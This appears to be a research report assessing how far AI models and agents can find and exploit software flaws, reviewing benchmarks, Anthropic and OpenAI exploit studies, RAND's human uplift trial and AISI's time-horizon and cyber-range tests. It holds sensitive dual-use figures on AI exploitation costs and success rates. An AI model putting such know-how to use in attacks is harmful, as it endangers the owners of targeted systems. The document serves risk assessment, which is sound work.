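Lee and Brumley prefer limits on turns because a time limit penalises models that run on slow servers. They note that ExploitGym's two-hour limit produced an eightfold difference in turns between models. Most of that difference came from Opus 4.7, which averaged 54 requests per task because it stopped early. The other models ranged from about 175 to 444 requests, a factor of two and a half. But turn limits ignore differences in price. An attempt by Mythos Preview cost four times as much as one by GPT-5.5, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make four attempts with GPT-5.5 for each one with Mythos Preview. However, GPT-5.5 produced no complete exploit in the main test, which gave it three attempts per flaw.

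Fixed checks are easier to trust than a model's opinion. ExploitGym uses an automatic check to establish whether the agent retrieved the secret, and a model to judge which flaw the agent used. Lee and Brumley's criticism of the model judge applies only to the second question. The model judge matters more in Anthropic's recent ExploitGym results, because each model judged its own exploits. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 in that test.

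ExploitBench and ExploitGym also supply source code, whereas an attacker targeting closed-source software would have to reverse engineer it. The competition challenges are closer to that situation.

### GPT-6 Cyber and the Linux kernel

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of GPT-6 Astra, to approved customers in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives its ExploitGym score as 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-5.5 solved 13% of the tasks in the original study. The three figures are comparable only if OpenAI used the original study's time limit and defence settings. All the models in that study solved 27% of the tasks between them, so the 48.5% score suggests that many of the tasks they failed are solvable.

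OpenAI reports that the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 of them (55%). GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited 166 with the same research software. The increase could come from finding more flaws, exploiting a larger share of them, or both.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the 948 as local privilege-escalation flaws, which let an attacker who can already run programs on a computer take full control of it. The run, including the search and the drafting of patches, cost $1.2 million in model fees, or about $1,270 per flaw. The specialists in RAND's records typically needed 22 days to develop one exploit. At ordinary specialist wages, that work would cost several times as much, though their exploits may have had to be more reliable and work on more systems.

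## Do gains in finding flaws carry over into working exploits?

Finding more flaws helps attackers in proportion to their skill at exploiting them, so it helps experts a lot and novices very little. The best paired tests fit this view. Some AI models in these tests crashed most of the programs they attacked but took control of none, while a model only slightly better at causing crashes took control of many.

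### Three chances multiplied together

A flaw leads to a working exploit only if the attacker finds it, triggers it and then exploits it. The expected number of exploits is therefore

expected exploits = flaws present × chance of finding × chance of triggering × chance of exploiting

Each chance assumes that the attacker has completed the stage before. For an invented program with 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

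| Attacker | Finding | Triggering | Exploiting | Expected exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 2.4 |
| Better at finding | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 3.6 |
| Better at exploiting | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 19.2 |
| Better at both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 28.8 |

Raising any one of the chances by half raises the total by half, but lower chances can rise further. The first attacker would have four exploits if its chance of finding a flaw rose to 100%, and 48 if its chance of exploiting one did. Raising the chance of finding a flaw by half also helps a skilled attacker more, adding 1.2 exploits when the chance of exploiting a flaw is 5% and 9.6 when it is 40%.

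A real attack has further stages. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that an exploit may work reliably on a test machine but still fail against a hardened target. Each extra stage multiplies the overall chance of success by another probability below one.

The formula also treats all flaws alike, but the 30 extra flaws that a better search would find in the invented program may differ from the first 60. If they were obscure and the attacker could exploit only 1% of those triggered, they would add 0.24 exploits instead of 1.2. If they were unusually useful and the attacker could exploit 10%, they would add 2.4.

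An attacker may also need only one exploit. If each of n triggered flaws gives an independent chance p of success, then

chance of at least one exploit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of turning each flaw into a working exploit, ten flaws give a 40% chance of at least one exploit, and twenty give 64%. A larger supply can help an attacker with few flaws and modest skill a lot. With 100 flaws the chance is above 99%, so more would add almost nothing.

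This calculation fails if the attacker's failures have a common cause. Suppose the 5% means that one attacker in 20 knows how to defeat a particular mitigation and can exploit every flaw, while the other 19 can exploit none. An attacker picked at random then has a 5% chance of success whether there are ten flaws or twenty.

### Anthropic's study of 39 recent patches

In a study of N-days published in June 2026, Xiao and colleagues gave Claude models the patches for 21 flaws in the Windows kernel and 18 in Firefox's JavaScript engine. They counted how many of these flaws each model could turn into a crash and how many it could turn into a full exploit.

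| Target | Model | Crashes | Exploits | Exploits per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows kernel (21 flaws) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Windows kernel (21 flaws) | Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Firefox engine (18 flaws) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Firefox engine (18 flaws) | Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 57% |

On Windows, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each crashed the kernel with 13 of the flaws and exploited none. Opus 4.8 crashed it with more flaws but also exploited none, while Mythos Preview exploited eight. If Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview were equally good at exploiting these flaws, a split at least as uneven as eight to zero would occur less than 1% of the time.

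Mythos Preview built four times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, mostly because it turned a larger share of its crashes into exploits. It caused 1.27 times as many crashes and exploited 3.14 times as large a share of them (1.27 × 3.14 ≈ 4).

A count of zero working exploits can hide partial progress. In several attempts on Windows, Opus 4.8 built primitives for reading and writing memory and learned a randomised address, but it could not combine them to take control.

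The controls were good. For Firefox, a crash counted only if the input crashed the old version and not the repaired one. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file that the JavaScript engine should not be able to reach, and it had to work on the old version but fail on the repaired one. For Windows, the graders rebuilt each submission and ran it from an account with few rights on a fresh virtual machine, where the exploit had to gain full control of the system. A language model then reviewed the result for cheating. Xiao and colleagues chose Windows flaws disclosed after the models' training data ended, and Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the Firefox flaws were also disclosed after that point, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

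Each model had three attempts at each flaw. On Firefox, each attempt could use three million tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes), and the exploit stage had its own three attempts, starting from a crashing input made in the first stage. Mythos Preview's 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in model fees, or $120 each, and its eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each. It built its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, whereas the specialists in RAND's records typically took weeks to build one. The model's times come from the fastest successful attempt at each flaw, so they apply to an attacker who can run several attempts at once.

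Anthropic switched off the safeguards on its public models for the study, so an ordinary customer might not get the same results. The Firefox exploits targeted only the JavaScript engine and did not have to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits assumed an attacker who could already run programs on the computer.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person without specialised expertise could now do this work for a few thousand dollars. The experiment is weaker evidence for this conclusion than for the models' abilities, because no novice took part and Anthropic's researchers built the test machines and prepared the decompiled code.

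### What a patch gives away

None of the models had to discover a flaw from scratch, because the patch pointed to it. An attacker with both the patched and unpatched versions of a program can also check whether a crash comes from that flaw.

For Windows, Xiao and colleagues gave the models both binaries, Microsoft's public symbols, a decompiled copy of the old version and a list of the functions that had changed. They also gave the type of flaw and its severity, taken from Microsoft's advisory. For Firefox, the models received the changed lines of source code, the name of the affected component, a severity rating and two builds with AddressSanitizer. The models did not receive the advisory or the test that Mozilla's developers had written for the fix.

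In the formula, the patch brought the chance of finding the flaw close to one. The study therefore compares triggering a flaw with exploiting it, and is only indirect evidence about finding zero-days. However, a realistic N-day attacker would have the same information. Even a vague hint can help. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found a flaw before its patch was public, working from a rough idea of what it concerned.

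A patch is less helpful when it is buried among other changes. *Patch2Vuln* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5.5 on 25 pairs of Ubuntu packages. Twenty pairs contained security fixes, and five were controls with no fix or only routine changes. The agent had to identify the fixed function from the two binaries and explain the flaw, without internet access, a security advisory or source code.

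The agent identified a relevant function in 10 of the 20 security pairs and gave an acceptable cause in 11. It correctly reported no flaws in the five controls. In six of the ten failures, the comparison software did not list the right function as a candidate, and in a seventh the function's code never reached the agent. When the agent received the right function, it succeeded in 10 of 13 cases. The ordinary software that selected the evidence limited the results more than the language model did. In one pair, the versions were so far apart that 496 functions had changed.

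The agent did not crash any of the programs. In the XML library Expat, it correctly located and explained an integer overflow, but the old and new versions behaved the same on 41 test inputs. David and Gervais allowed the agent to choose only from a fixed set of safe tests and told it not to produce attack instructions, so the result is weak evidence about whether the agent could have caused a crash. It does show that someone can understand a flaw without being able to trigger it.

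Agents are better at triggering flaws when they have more freedom to experiment. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents given only the patch reproduced more than half of 100 known Linux kernel flaws, and 64% when allowed repeated runs.

### Flaws triggered and exploited in stripped binaries

In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using stripped binaries and no advisory. Their 100 tasks come from real flaws in 53 open-source projects. Each agent received the vulnerable and repaired binaries. It had to produce an input that caused a memory error only in the vulnerable version and, separately, retrieve a secret from a running copy of the program. The models' developers had again switched off their safeguards.

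| Agent | Target flaw triggered (of 100) | Program exploited (of 100) | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | $28 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | $15 |
| Kimi Code with Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | $38 |

Codex and Claude Code triggered almost the same number of flaws, but Codex exploited more than three times as many programs. Among the 22 programs that at least one agent exploited, Claude Code got no further than a crash on 13 and Codex on two, so unexploitable flaws don't explain the gap. Effort may explain part of it, because Codex averaged 286 model calls per task and Claude Code averaged 116, but Kimi Code made the most calls and exploited nothing.

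Comparing types of flaw also showed that a crash that is easy to cause is not always useful for an exploit. Codex triggered all ten flaws in which a program frees memory incorrectly, but exploited only one of those programs. It exploited eight of the 15 programs whose flaw made them use an invalid memory address.

Wijayadi and colleagues graded the tasks by the complexity of the program, the patch and the required input. From the simplest group to the most complex, the share of flaws that Codex triggered fell from 95% to 85%, while the share of programs it exploited rose from 15% (3 of 20) to 27.5% (11 of 40). The researchers suggest that larger programs may give an attacker more to work with. The groups are small, so the rise could be chance, but the results do not support the idea that harder-to-find flaws are less useful to an attacker.

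Standard defences still stopped most of the attacks. The team took the 20 programs that Codex had exploited and rebuilt them with these defences on. Codex then triggered 15 of the flaws and exploited two of the programs. Chance and technical failures in the test may explain some of the drop.

Wijayadi and colleagues also came close to changing only the finding stage. They ran Codex on 20 tasks with and without the repaired binary. With it, Codex triggered 18 flaws instead of 11 and exploited five programs instead of two. If the figures are reliable, making flaws easier to find led to more exploits.

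There are two reasons for caution. First, the repaired binary can also help with later stages, because the agent can use it to check its work. Second, in a separate test of repeated runs on 20 tasks, a single Codex run triggered 68% of the flaws and exploited 12% of the programs on average, which is closer to the result without the repaired binary (55% and 10%) than with it (90% and 25%). If the tasks and settings were the same, luck could explain most of the benefit.

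### How a larger supply helps a capable attacker

The strongest evidence that finding flaws helps attackers build exploits comes from attackers, human or AI, who could already do much of the other work. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes using AI to find about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel and turning one of the flaws into an exploit that won a $10,000 reward from Google. The AI agent was stuck on one obstacle for two days until a human specialist supplied the missing idea. The agent then completed the remaining steps.

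A novice with the same 200 crashes and the same agent would probably have stopped at that obstacle. The specialists could use AI both to find more flaws and to do much of the work of exploiting one. The team was studying discovery and did not try to exploit all 200, so more than one may have been exploitable. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models might need less help.

Exploiting one flaw can also require finding another. Ament and colleagues gave the openly available model GLM 5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, for about $1,000 each once the test environment was ready. Attacks on the most recent versions also required a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's protections. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about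 $100,000 of computing.

Similarly, in four of its successful runs on CyberBinGym, Codex judged the patched flaw too weak to be useful and looked for a better one in the same program. Agents that are good at finding flaws can therefore be more selective about which ones they exploit. In the formula, better finding would then also raise the chance of exploiting, so the stages are not fully separate.

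Finding flaws can be the main obstacle when exploiting them is simple. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Their flaws are often mistakes in logic, so an attacker has no memory mitigations to defeat. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* describes a benchmark that separately scores the detection, repair and exploitation of such flaws. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) recounts that the best agent detected 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. Human hints raised one agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%. EVMbench's designers concluded that discovery was the main bottleneck.

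Peng and colleagues dispute this. They tested five agents on each of 22 real thefts that took place after the models' release. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but all 110 exploit attempts failed. These attempts were harder than EVMbench's because the agents had no hints, had to prepare the necessary funds, and had to finish with a profit. The two results are compatible if the agents could exploit a flaw when the test had prepared everything else, but could not yet carry out a whole theft. The experiments took place in February and March 2026, so they are weak evidence about current models.

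### One ability or two?

Models that are better at finding flaws are usually better at exploiting them too. Skill at finding flaws may produce skill at exploiting them, or general improvements in reasoning and persistence may produce both. If general improvements produce both, a rising detection score is a warning that exploitation may soon improve, even if the extra flaws found contribute little to that improvement.

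The effect of reasoning effort on CyberBinGym scores supports the idea of a shared cause. On 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 with no extended reasoning triggered six flaws and exploited none. At the maximum setting, it triggered 18 and exploited five, at 13 times the cost.

A shared ability could also explain why exploits seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a crash takes two steps, a full exploit takes twelve, and a model has the same chance q of completing each step. The crash rate is q² and the exploit rate is q¹², so

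exploit rate = (crash rate)⁶

The sixth power is chosen to match Mythos Preview's results on the 21 Windows flaws, where the rule gives 8.3 exploits from 18 crashes. The other models provide a rough test:

| Model | Crashes | Exploits the rule predicts | Actual exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 18 | 8.3 | 8 |

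A small gain in crashes can therefore come with a large gain in exploits, even without any separate exploitation skill. But under this rule, the three weaker models together should have built about five exploits, and they built none. The steps after a crash may have been harder than the steps before it, or Mythos Preview may have gained skills that crash counts don't measure.

*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench. This reversal suggests that the two scores don't depend on a single ability, although CyberGym scores near the maximum are a poor way to rank models.

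The same model also became much better at exploitation. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for its predecessor, which has the same base model. Z.ai, the developer, acknowledged that the new model was still better at finding and verifying flaws than at exploiting them in depth. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) still found, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that it could build complete exploits without human help.

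The two news reports differ on what caused the improvement. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities, in which case that practice may have carried over to exploitation. KrASIA reports that Z.ai did not train it as a dedicated security model and that the abilities emerged from broader training. If so, a general improvement probably made the model better at both finding and exploiting flaws.

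### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A tester could separate the effect of more flaws from the effect of more skill by swapping flaws between models. A weaker and a stronger model would each search the same unfamiliar programs, without patches or advisories. Each would then try to exploit both sets of crashes, with equal budgets, repeated runs and the usual mitigations on. For the invented program with 100 flaws, the formula predicts:

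| Source of the crashes | Exploits by the weaker model | Exploits by the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (48 crashes) | 2.4 | 19.2 |
| Stronger model (72 crashes) | 3.6 | 28.8 |

If a model built more exploits from the second set than from the first, the larger supply of flaws would explain the difference. Similar totals would mean that the extra flaws were of little use. Any difference between the two models on the same set of crashes would show the effect of exploitation skill. Human specialists could also try both sets, which would directly test whether AI discovery helps people who already know how to write exploits.

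To test for a shared ability, developers would have to change the training. They could train one copy of a model only to find flaws, then give it and the original the same crashes to exploit. If the trained copy did better, skill at finding flaws would have carried over. Otherwise, general improvements would more likely explain why the two skills usually rise together.

The experiment would need many flaws because exploits are rare. Distinguishing 2.4 exploits from 3.6 with reasonable confidence would take a set of programs with roughly 1,700 flaws, which would yield about 40 exploits in one case and 60 in the other. If the stronger model wrote the exploits, roughly 200 flaws would be enough.

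## How much does AI help an attacker in controlled trials and official assessments?

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial that compares people who are given AI with people who aren't. When RAND ran one with 2025 chatbots, it found little measurable benefit. Within months, AI agents completed the same attacks almost unaided. Most official assessments have no human participants and infer uplift from what a model can do alone.

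### RAND's trial of 157 people

RAND ran its trial between September 2025 and January 2026 for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Aguirre and colleagues gave half of the 157 participants access to leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and put the other half in control groups without AI. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds. They worked on three attack chains, each a series of challenges that added up to a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

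On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain differences of that size. These headline results count only finished attacks, so they don't show whether AI helped more with finding a flaw or with exploiting it.

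AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because AI seemed to give people basic skills or the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally at every step. Such an early gain produces few extra attacks if novices have almost no chance of completing the later stages.

AI may also have saved time. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither difference was statistically significant. Comparing only the people who finished can understate the benefit, because any slow novices who finished only because of AI would make the AI group look slower, even though they had gained the most.

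Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer because of its safeguards, and 40% of that half, or about one in five of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-up questions. An attacker using a model without safeguards might therefore gain more than the trial measured, though the refusals make the trial more realistic for attackers who rely on public chatbots.

### Gains too small for the trial to detect

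A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that AI had no effect. The margin of error for the difference between two groups' completion rates is roughly

1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) ÷ n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people. Suppose there were 80 novices, split evenly, and 50% finished with AI and 32% without. The margin of error would be about 21 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 18 points, a trial would need about 226 novices. Detecting a gain of 5 points would take more than 3,000 people.

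The trial also provides only weak evidence that novices gained more than technical participants. Their gains differ by 13 points, but with 80 people in each skill group, the margin of error for that difference would be about 30 points.

If 78 people attempt one of the harder chains with AI and none finishes, the true completion rate is probably below about 4% (a rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the number of people). This is good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not let most people like the participants carry out a difficult attack in a day. But AI could have raised the completion rate from 0.1% to 2% without the trial detecting it. Among 10,000 would-be attackers, that would mean 200 successes instead of 10.

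### Do novices or experts gain more?

Others compared people with and without AI before RAND did. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes an experiment from June 2023 in which people with different levels of experience played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines. Meta ran an uplift trial in 2024, but models have improved so much since then that its results are mainly of historical interest.

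Counting partial progress makes it easier to detect a modest gain. *Script Kiddie Uplift* measured how many steps 38 novices completed in 101 attempts at eight tasks. Those who had code written by AI models got 0.88 steps further on average than those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). They also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

A separate analysis in the same study, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a random person with the code would do better than a random person without it, with a confidence interval of 46% to 72%. That interval includes 50%, which would mean no effect. Together, the two analyses are moderate evidence of a small gain, but eight tasks are too few to measure it precisely.

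Competition results suggest that beginners sometimes gain less from AI than experts. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams with AI were considerably more productive, but less-skilled teams with AI had weaker results. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that chose it may have differed in other ways. In later company data, described in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026), AI-assisted teams were faster, but the top human team solved more challenges.

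One likely reason is that a chatbot's usefulness depends on how well the user writes prompts. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that experts at a live contest wrote prompts with more technical detail, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. This doesn't necessarily contradict RAND's tentative finding that novices gained more on an easy chain, because a chatbot may be able to get a beginner through an easy task even if only an expert can use its help on a hard one.

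### How agents made the user's skill unnecessary

After the trial, Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to the agent Claude Code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in less than an hour. The human participants had eight hours. Model fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process stopped responding.

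A person using a chatbot has to ask a useful question, recognise a useful answer, run the suggested command correctly and report any errors. A mistake at any step can end the attack, however good the model is. An agent does all of this itself and can correct many of its own errors.

A calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a novice without AI has a 70% chance of completing each one. A chatbot gives correct advice 95% of the time, but the novice applies it correctly only 80% of the time, so the chance of completing each step rises to 76%. An agent using the same model completes each step 95% of the time.

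| Attacker | Chance per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 70% | 2.8% |
| Novice with a chatbot | 76% | 6.4% |
| Agent working alone | 95% | 60% |

A trial the size of RAND's would probably not detect the chatbot's 3.6-point gain. But the same model, working as an agent, would succeed more than half the time. The uplift for a novice who can start the agent is therefore almost the agent's full success rate. An expert who would have succeeded anyway mainly saves time.

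The agents also had newer models, so separating the effect of using agents from that of newer models would require testing the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as chatbots. Sperisen and colleagues ran the agents themselves, so their conclusion that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same is an inference, though a plausible one given how little the prompts contained. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) observed a novice using an agent system and compared the results with those of 29 earlier contestants, but one person is too small a sample to establish what novices in general would gain.

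Two features of the follow-up may have made the agents look better than they would in a real attack. One agent used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Also, nobody was trying to detect or stop the attacks. Sperisen and colleagues therefore call for tests with active defenders, and point out that AI may be helping defenders as well.

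Restrictions on commercial models may not prevent attackers from getting this kind of help. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model released in June 2026 that anyone can download, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on its short, self-contained cyber tasks. The result suggests that a model without enforceable safeguards reached a similar level about four months after Opus 4.6, although AISI's tasks were not the challenges RAND used.

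### How AISI measures time horizons

AISI's best-known measure of a model's cyber ability is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. The tasks require a model to identify and exploit weaknesses in a target, using skills such as reverse engineering. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the time for the rest. It then measures how often the model succeeds and uses the results to estimate its time horizon.

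Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model's own working time doesn't affect the figure. If horizons double every d months, the horizon after m months is

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(m/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

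A study by Lyptus Research found a similar pace. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study tested ten security professionals and estimated that AI's horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours at a 50% success rate, which isn't comparable with AISI's horizons at an 80% success rate.

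The method stops working when a model solves nearly every task. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, so AISI can't distinguish a time horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

Six tasks are also a small sample. If a model could solve only 61% of all tasks of that length, it would still have about a 5% chance of solving all six chosen at random. Running the same six again would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from which tasks AISI happened to include.

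AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly because success rates without the limit are too high for it to calculate a time horizon. The scores therefore understate what an attacker could do with more money. In separate AISI tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, runs cost around $10 on average and always less than $60, which many attackers could afford.

A time horizon shows roughly how much expert work a model can replace, which helps in judging what a novice with an agent might achieve. It doesn't measure uplift, because no attacker uses the model in the test. Each task also combines finding a weakness with exploiting it, so a rising horizon doesn't show which skill has improved.

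### Twelve successful attacks on one simulated network

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many connected steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two of them, a company network that took 32 steps to attack and an industrial control system that took seven. Each tenfold increase in computing added a similar amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. Both networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started with access to them. By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten.

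AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the next range, a much harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

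If each run had the same independent chance of success, 12 successes in 12 runs would imply that this chance was probably above 78%. That is strong evidence of reliability on one network, but weak evidence of how much success would vary between networks. The conditions also made success easier, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

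The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still treated the advance as urgent, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day as AISI's results, that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The warning doesn't depend on a precise estimate of uplift. If an agent can complete an attack for $50, many people who could never have attempted one may now be able to, provided they can get an unrestricted model of similar ability.

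### Google DeepMind's attempt to measure costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose measuring how much AI reduces the cost of an attack. They argue that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of stages that used to keep less capable attackers out.

The researchers derived seven typical attack chains from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. For each stage, they consider the time, labour and knowledge a human attacker needs, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. They call a stage a bottleneck if it is a serious obstacle for the attacker. They compare the collection of attacks to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation, since its contents can change as attackers adopt new methods.

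How much faster discovery helps an attacker depends on how long the rest of the attack takes. Suppose a specialist needs 10 days to find a flaw, 22 to build an exploit and 8 to carry out the attack, or 40 in total. Cutting discovery time by 90% would save 9 days, less than a quarter of the total. Cutting exploit development time by the same percentage would save almost 20 days, about half the total.

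Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 50 challenges covering different stages of an attack and tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on them. It solved 12, including six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that the model could not significantly help with high-impact attacks, although AI could make existing attacks faster and easier to repeat. Their conclusion applies only to this model, which is now very old.

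The framework remains useful, partly because it covers stages that other tests neglect, such as avoiding detection and keeping access to a network. But the challenges test the model alone, so someone still has to judge how many days of human work a solved challenge would save.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* makes this kind of judgement explicit. Security experts estimated, with ranges, how a model with a given benchmark score would change the factors in one attack scenario. The project also tried using language models to make the estimates so that it could cover more scenarios. The figures show what informed people expect, but nobody has checked them against attackers working with and without AI. RAND's experience is a reason for caution, because an estimate based on people using chatbots would have missed what agents could soon do on the same challenges.

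### Thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

AI companies set thresholds for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum has collected its members' definitions, including these four:

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Comparison with non-AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None specified |
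| OpenAI, Critical | Build working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal | None specified |
| Anthropic, Cyber Operations | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Implied, but no baseline named |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Implied, but no baseline named |

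OpenAI's thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, so testers can apply them without a human control group. The other two require judging how much the model adds. Amazon's threshold, mentioned earlier, is unusual because it explicitly counts only help beyond what other public tools provide.

The Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" and "material" leave developers to decide how much uplift is too much. It also notes that companies' frameworks mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally don't set thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups. This is a serious gap if better vulnerability discovery helps capable attackers most, as the tests of finding and exploiting flaws suggest.

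In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working exploits. These tests don't measure how much a novice would gain from the model, but OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't require that.

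### The assessments against the five rules

The five rules from fuzzing research also apply to these studies, with completed tasks replacing verified flaws in human trials and attack simulations.

| Assessment | Strong non-AI baseline | Equal budgets | Repeats and spread | Verified results | Unseen targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's human trial | Partly: people without AI | Partly: AI fees came on top of people's time | Yes, but too few people to detect modest gains | Yes: completed challenges | Unclear |
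| RAND's test of agents | Partly: the earlier participants | No: newer models and far less time | Weak: only upper limits on time and cost | Yes: completed challenges | Partly: one agent used another's progress |
| *Script Kiddie Uplift* | Weak: internet only | Unclear | Yes: 101 attempts, with confidence intervals | Yes: completed steps | Unclear |
| AISI's time horizons | Partly: experts' times, many of them estimates | Only between models | Yes, but with just six long tasks | Yes: completed tasks | Unclear |
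| AISI's Zero Energy test | No: it compares models | Not applicable | Yes, but on one network | Yes: completed attacks | Yes, apart from the accidental head start |
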